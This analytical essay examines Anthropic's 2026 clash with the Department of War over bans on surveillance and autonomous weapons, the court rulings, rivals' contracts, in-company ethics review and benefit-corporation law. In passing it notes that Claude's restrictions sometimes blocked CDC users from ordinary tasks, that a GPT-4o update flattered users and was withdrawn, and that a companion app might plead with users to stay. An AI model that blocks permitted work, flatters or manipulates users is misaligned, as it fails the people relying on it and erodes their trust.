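AI companies face pressure from rivals that win their customers, and also from governments, which as customers can insist on uses the companies would rather forbid. Governments also have legal powers that no other customer has. The harm from weapons and surveillance falls mostly on people other than the buyer and the supplier, so any limit on these uses has to come from the law or from the supplier.

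### How a use restriction works

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values and refuse some tasks. It runs separate safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy that customers must accept to use the model.

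Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, relies more on the usage policy. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also cannot change or switch off a model that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has already installed. To alter Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

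Anthropic is in much the same position as a landlord who bans smoking but may not enter the house. The ban has some effect, because many tenants keep their word and the landlord can end the lease after a breach. But the landlord will probably learn of a breach only if somebody mentions it. Anthropic is even further removed, because it supplies the department partly through contractors such as Palantir, a data-analysis company.

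A policy clause permitting "all lawful uses" forbids only what is illegal, so its limits change whenever the law does, and the government is usually the first to interpret the law. A ban on a named use still applies even if that use is legal.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of its employees protested, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google could still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

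The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, a trivial sum for Google, but some managers hoped it would lead to much larger ones. After Google withdrew, Palantir took on the work and later became Maven's main software supplier.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but its AI principles no longer list forbidden uses.

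This is a good argument for working with democratic armed forces, which the old principles already allowed, but it does not explain why Google had to drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million. The timing does not prove that Google dropped the pledge in order to win such work, but keeping it would have become more expensive.

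### Anthropic's two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, permitting foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The Department of Defense accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

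In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to all the department's contracts for AI services.

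Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause, though a more reliable model could remove that objection.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*), but it rejected any restrictions, citing national security (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing over who would have the right to decide on such uses in future.

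The department had become more suspicious of Anthropic in January. After the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can only ask, but Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

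Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant declaring it essential to national security.

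Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### Two designations under two laws

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic received two letters about the designation on 4 March, each based on a different law. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

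| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Written after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
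| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

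In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. In it he warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to installed models. The government then conceded that Claude posed no more technical risk than any other opaque AI model, and instead cited a lack of trust. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here" on a new contract.

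The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. One was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem and that nobody at the agency thought it was malicious.

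The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions may be noble. They also considered it irrelevant that the company could not reach models already installed, because the department will need newer versions and Anthropic decides how to train them.

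Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", covers only subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law does not apply to a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicate the kind of threat it meant.

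Because the two laws define the risk differently, the rulings on them can both be correct, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts disagree on free speech. The appeals judges found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They observed, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the company had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without reprisal. Lin noted that the restrictions had also been in place for two years without reprisal, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement.

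The timing can't settle this, because Amodei made his final refusal and his public criticism in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin, but he also listed the restrictive terms as a reason for concern. Lin and the D.C. Circuit may disagree partly because they applied different burdens of proof. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the action.

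On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

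For now, the department may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing Hegseth's much wider ban, which would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

### What the refusal put at risk

The $200 million agreement was small for Anthropic. At its maximum value, it would be worth $75 million over nine months, about 0.2% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If losing it had been the only penalty, keeping the two restrictions would have cost Anthropic little.

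Anthropic told the California court that the designation and the wider ban could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most the agreement could be worth in a year. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

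Anthropic made these estimates to persuade a judge, but the government offered no evidence against them. The worst of the estimated outcomes did not happen. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since February, and Lin attributed the rise to her order suspending the ban. The government had raised the shadow price of the restrictions by making Anthropic's other business depend on whether it kept them.

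Anthropic's refusal is better evidence than its ban on ads in Claude that the company will risk losing money to keep an ethical limit, because it knew of the threat before it refused. But it had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, so the limits it kept were much narrower than those it started with. Refusing may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers.

### The terms that rivals accepted

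Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had each received agreements worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems.

OpenAI announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also reflected the company's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and its insistence that humans be responsible for the use of force. The clause on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control, so a change of policy could loosen it. After criticism, OpenAI added wording that its system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

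OpenAI relied more on technical limits. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he had a commercial interest in saying so. A working filter might stop more misuse than a promise nobody can check, but outsiders have no way to test OpenAI's filter.

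Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April covering "any lawful government purpose". Press accounts said the agreement described mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as unintended uses, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

The appeals ruling makes OpenAI's approach less secure than it looks. If training a model to refuse some military tasks creates a supply-chain risk, using filters to block such tasks may create one too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

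### Claude and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The US military was still using Claude because of the phase-out period. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google had left, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

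One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Claude had any part in choosing that target.

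Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His uncertainty is unsurprising, because Anthropic cannot read the prompts. For the same reason, his assurance about human decisions rests on what the customer has told him or on how the system is supposed to work.

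Even full compliance with Anthropic's terms might not have prevented such a strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though many people may have worked in parallel, so the time spent on each target cannot be inferred from this rate. A ban on autonomous weapons allows an officer to approve a computer's suggestion after a glance or after an hour of checking, because a human is involved in the decision either way. The supplier cannot tell which happened.

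### How other AI firms see defence work

Few AI companies have publicly quarrelled with the Pentagon over ethics. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms to find out what attracts firms to defence work and what puts them off. The firms varied in size, maturity, location and experience of the defence market. He then interviewed some of the respondents to learn why they answered as they did.

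Bowne found that the industry regards the department as an attractive customer. He names contract law and the procurement process among the most significant obstacles, because firms prefer contracts that are quick, flexible and open to negotiation. The survey also covered whether firms trusted the department to use AI ethically and were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, but his summary of the findings does not list ethical objections among the main obstacles.

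If ethics rarely decides whether a firm works with the department, the department can usually replace a supplier that refuses. But the survey is limited evidence for this. Bowne finished it in early 2023, before most firms had products like today's chatbots, and its varied sample of firms is weak evidence about the few that can build the most capable models. He was also serving in the American armed forces and wanted to help the department attract companies, so firms with strong objections to military work may have been less willing to answer his questions, or to answer them frankly.

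### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, the head of Anthropic cannot be voted out. A company could also draw its lines badly or to suit its politics, and soldiers might discover this in the middle of an operation.

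The government had one fairly concrete example of this danger. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but the department had good reason to reject this arrangement, because no commander would want to depend on a phone call to the company during a war.

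Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, so the dispute was not simply between technologists and the military. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right not to supply a product for two purposes, and offered to help the department switch suppliers. An elected government's authority over its army does not by itself oblige companies to sell it whatever it asks for. A model's maker also knows things about the model's failures that the buyer may not, which gives the maker a reason to say that the model is unfit for a use, even a legal one.

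The veto argument is strongest when only one company can supply a vital technology, because its terms then in effect become national policy. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that the department had alternatives. As Lin stressed, Hegseth was free to let the contract lapse and buy elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also notes that the department used a rarely invoked security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

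The case for refusing in order to prevent harm is also weaker when other suppliers are available. If OpenAI, Google or xAI provides what Anthropic withholds, Anthropic avoids taking part, but people under surveillance benefit only if the refusal delays the use, draws public attention to it or persuades other companies to refuse. Congress could protect them more reliably by limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. Contracts allowing "all lawful uses" would then exclude the prohibited uses for every supplier, and no company would lose a contract by insisting on those limits.

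## How staff negotiate limits inside a company

Dario Amodei could turn down the Pentagon's terms because he runs Anthropic. Most employees who think a product crosses an ethical line have no such power. They have to persuade a colleague who can delay the launch, and that colleague's targets often depend on launching.

### From a worry to a launch decision

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics teams at technology companies. They had approached more than 150, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may leave out the people who would have risked the most by taking part.

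An objection typically began when a member of an ethics team noticed, for example, that a model worked worse for some groups of users. They took the problem to the product manager, who controlled the budget and timetable. Product teams were usually friendly, but a fix could mean collecting new data or relabelling the old, and the ethics team often had no money for either. Product teams also tended to ask for a review late, after they had trained the model and set a launch date. If the manager refused, the ethics worker could look for a more senior ally, but one former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would delay somebody else's launch over an ethical problem.

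Many managers may never hear an objection. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an ethics team at their company. A director at another firm said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the firm for racial bias in its algorithms.

Staff learn to present ethical concerns as matters of product quality or regulatory risk. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and instead offered to help it make a better product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports similar accounts from 26 professionals in the United States. The arguments that persuaded product teams were that regulators might act and that the change would improve quality.

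These arguments work well when the problem is a measurement failure, because the company also wants a better product. They are much less useful when the problem is a conflict of interest. A companion app that pleads with users to stay may be legal and work as designed, in which case an employee who objects cannot report a defect.

### When only the benefit has a number

A product team can usually estimate what a limit costs by running an A/B test, but it can seldom put a figure on the harm the limit prevents. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees was an intern at a company that depended on engagement, where he looked for evidence that its platform caused harm in real life. To justify slowing the product down, the evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

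This demand can be hard to meet, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company gives a new chatbot to 10,000 users and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. Ten people in the old group have a mental health crisis during the test. The new version causes one extra crisis per 5,000 users, so its group has about 12. Chance often produces a gap that small, and a standard statistical test would detect the harm only about one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, the company would need about 340,000 users in each group. If the company launches the new version to 100 million people, the same rate of harm would mean 20,000 extra crises. A rise of a few per cent in daily use would be much easier to detect, because nearly every user contributes to that figure.

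When the person who objects has to provide proof, the company is more likely to launch, even if nobody intends this. The team that thought an update to GPT-4o was too flattering was in this position. It had an impression to weigh against figures from users.

Better measures would help staff negotiate limits, but poor ones can make things worse. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Most said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, and some considered misleading measures a bigger threat than missing ones. Staff on product teams often had to express their results in clicks, new users or lost customers, which barely change when a product change protects one user in 5,000.

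### From volunteers to job titles

At the time of those interviews, staff were improvising much of this work. Eleven of the 26 people volunteered to do it outside their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted after bad press or under legal pressure, so some staff got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes the beliefs that shaped ethics work inside companies. It draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most interviewees were responsible for ethics as part of their job. People in the industry tended to assume that talented engineers were the best judges of the moral problems their products raised, that these problems had technical solutions, and that a company could go no further on ethics than the market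 allowed. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money".

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Before 2022, developers who tested for unfair treatment of different groups often did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Since 2023, studies have found more specialist jobs, routine tests and compulsory internal rules. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

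Recognition of ethics staff has grown more than the priority companies give their work. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put ethics work behind other AI development, and recent studies still report complaints about deadlines and understaffing. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to accommodate ethics work.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the studies used. Only two ran controlled experiments. Ethics staff can describe how a company treated their objection, but they may not know why an executive overruled it. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though the findings are unflattering to the industry.

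### When ethics work becomes a target

Routine ethics work needs records and pass marks, and people can start to aim for these instead of safer products. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness tools to engineers, who asked what score they had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" A busy team needs an answer, but once it has one, it has little reason to look for problems beyond the pass mark. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of systems tuned to pass a demographic parity test, which checks whether a system makes favourable decisions at the same rate for every group. Such a system can still discriminate through other characteristics correlated with group membership.

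Staff can also get around a limit by choosing which test results to present. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones were appropriate, then defended their model with the measures they had picked. A model that has a 70% chance of failing each of ten unrelated tests still has a 97% chance of passing at least one.

Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists may offer only "the illusion of completion". They compare the danger to NASA's work before the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers there had followed their risk procedures responsibly but still came to treat repeated warning signs as normal.

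Checklists also do some good. Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought a checklist could bring in an expert who would question the team more closely, though it would not fix a product by itself. Some companies have made good documentation part of their employees' performance targets, and Deng and colleagues report that this has kept people doing laborious work that used to depend on goodwill. Such a target is a sensible way to get documents written, but meeting it is weak evidence that anybody acts on them before a launch.

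*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. This is closer to the real aim than counting reviews, but people could game it too. A product team could leave in trivial faults for reviewers to find, and each one removed would count as a changed decision.

### Is it ethics washing?

Ethics washing means using ethics work to improve a company's reputation without changing its decisions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes it as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

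An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure does not measure what share of their recommendations companies ignored.

Other evidence suggests that companies are not merely pretending. Ethics staff sometimes get products changed, though their success depends heavily on whom they are dealing with. Outsiders probably undercount these successes because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations drop AI systems or never build them, lists ethical concerns among the reasons.

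In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company's real ethical oversight loses influence as competition shortens deadlines and shifts authority elsewhere. He finds signs of this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. These sources provide little evidence of what happened in launch meetings. All four companies also face strong competition, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of competition from those of company size or management.

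The interviews fit Frimpong's account better than they fit the idea of a deliberate sham, since most of the obstacles they describe are deadlines, budgets and missing authority. The distinction matters because a company whose reviewers have lost time and authority could restore both, whereas one that wants only to appear ethical would need outside pressure to change.

### Letters and dissolved teams

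Staff have more influence when a company cannot easily replace them. Few people can build or test the most advanced models, and rivals compete to hire them. In 2018, Google decided to leave Project Maven after thousands of employees protested.

A later campaign achieved less. It opposed Project Nimbus, a May 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts how hundreds of workers signed letters and demonstrated against the contract. The dispute was still unresolved in 2024, when Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices. Nimbus was reportedly worth $1.2 billion to the two companies, more than a hundred times Maven's reported initial value, so dropping the contract would have cost far more.

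In July 2023, OpenAI created a superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share never came close to 20%.

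The promise was also weaker than it sounded. On one reading, it gave the team 5% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power in each of four years. If the company's total doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth without OpenAI breaking the promise.

Spreading safety researchers across a company can work well because it puts them next to the people who build the products. But reorganisations break up the relationships that ethics staff rely on. The intern who searched for evidence of harm, for example, had three bosses in three months.

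### Speaking out and resigning

People who leave a company can criticise it freely only if they have not signed an agreement that forbids it. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such a promise, known as a non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause allowing it should not have been in its documents. The company then released most former employees from the agreement. Even without such an agreement, people who hold shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value.

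In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet covers many of the risks that worried them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the question of whether protection should extend to contractors, which would cost companies more. This matters because contractors may also learn of harmful uses. In *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a data worker describes feeling powerless after realising that data they had labelled might have helped train AI weapons.

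*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends a ban on retaliation modelled on American financial law, along with rewards for people who report wrongdoing. It also warns that companies might use a very generous scheme as an argument against audits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that employees may withhold information from outside reviewers because evidence that a company knew of a danger could later help prove negligence.

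A researcher can also resign in public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was worried about unsafe practices and thought people were underestimating what AI could do. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

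Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Rosenbacke and colleagues specify that he meant a plan for aligning superintelligence. Within days, Amodei called for a slower pace.

Coxon's resignation drew a surge of public interest, and the chief executives' own statements then increased it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). It is harder to tell whether the resignation changed any decision at Anthropic, because Amodei also had to respond to the breach at Hugging Face. Coxon also gave up whatever influence he had over the company's next model by leaving.

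### Designs for a stronger veto

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups wanted employees, committees and board members to be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. Taken literally, this would block too many safe products. If 20 reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 5% of safe products, about 64% of safe products will draw at least one objection. A company therefore has to decide which objections stop a launch and who rules on the rest.

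Staff can write release rules before anyone knows which product they will block. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level set in advance. Someone who objects to a release then doesn't have to win an argument on launch day. Such rules can hold, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6.1 Astra. But they cover only the harms people foresaw, and the tests that could block an OpenAI release in April 2025 did not cover flattery. A company can also rewrite its rules once they become expensive, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with their safety frameworks.

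A safety lead who is independent of the product team can act on harms that no rule mentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. They also want protection like that of Toyota production-line workers, who can pull a cord to stop the factory without fear of punishment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. It makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 25% for its "speak-up culture". The framework lets employees raise concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns separately, so the score may understate how well staff are protected.

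At America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a decision can take the matter to a panel, stay anonymous by using a representative, and appeal if the panel's answer seems inadequate. This lets employees challenge decisions without giving each of them an absolute veto. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests the process as a model for AI. At an AI company, it would help most if the company delayed a disputed launch until the panel had answered.

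Independence can also leave safety staff too far from the work. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, but staff in a separate safety office may not hear about a problem until the product is nearly finished.

An independent lead still cannot do much if every objection has to come with figures. The company can instead pause a launch to investigate doubtful qualitative evidence, such as an experienced tester's sense that something is wrong. Suppose releasing a harmful product does 20 times as much damage as a two-week delay. If one in ten vague worries turns out to be right, delaying for all ten does half as much damage as releasing the one harmful product. OpenAI adopted a version of this approach after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

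The calculation depends on whose losses the company counts. If users bear 19 of the 20 and the company counts only its own loss of 1, it will never find a delay worthwhile. The rule also needs a time limit, so that a vague worry can delay a useful product long enough for a better test, but not indefinitely.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each warning before the decision, and to name anyone who overrides it. Reviewers would later check whether that person disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, and would not judge them by the outcome alone. If only outcomes counted, people might protect their record by refusing every risk, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to test their ability to stop a launch while independent observers watch. A company could begin with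 a minor update, by having a tester raise a planned objection and checking whether the launch waits.

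## Company structures meant to protect a mission

Even if a safety lead can stop a launch, the chief executive can dismiss the safety lead, the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. An ethical limit that costs money therefore lasts only as long as the people who elect the directors accept the cost. In most companies those people are the shareholders, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who holds this power.

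### What directors owe shareholders

Delaware company law governs Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does most large American companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders, not their own. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they may not break the law for profit. Within these limits they have wide discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts leave a decision alone if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it. A board that turns down an erotic chatbot because it fears for the company's reputation doesn't have to prove that the damage would have outweighed the revenue.

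A board gets into legal difficulty if it openly sacrifices shareholders' money to benefit others. In a 2010 Delaware case, the two men who controlled the classified-ads site craigslist wanted to keep most of its listings free as a community service. They adopted a defensive share plan to protect that culture from eBay, which owned more than a quarter of the company. The judge struck down the plan because directors of a for-profit company have to promote its value for shareholders, but he didn't order craigslist to charge for its listings. Directors can apparently be generous for years, as long as they don't build the company's structure around putting shareholders second.

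### What a public benefit corporation changes

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

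The law does not set how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. Suppose a product would earn shareholders $2 billion and do $3 billion of harm to other people. The board of a public benefit corporation may refuse to sell it and openly give the harm as its reason. The board may also sell it, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The structure mostly allows directors to protect a mission and does little to require it.

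Only shareholders can sue directors for balancing profit and mission badly, so a user or bystander harmed by the product cannot bring such a case. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares if that is less. OpenAI was unlisted and worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so shareholders would have needed a combined stake of $10 billion. At Anthropic, which is now listed, an activist with $2 million of shares could sue.

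The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, though it needs no outside auditor. Anthropic (2026) exceeds these requirements by promising to publish its *Public Benefit Report* every year and ending it with a commentary from its trustees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. Her examples include protein design, reports on an Ebola outbreak and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that Claude helped to find. They are impressive, but in all of them Anthropic does good when people use its product. To learn how it handles a conflict between its mission and its revenue, a reader would need examples of revenue it gave up.

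### Alphabet and its founders

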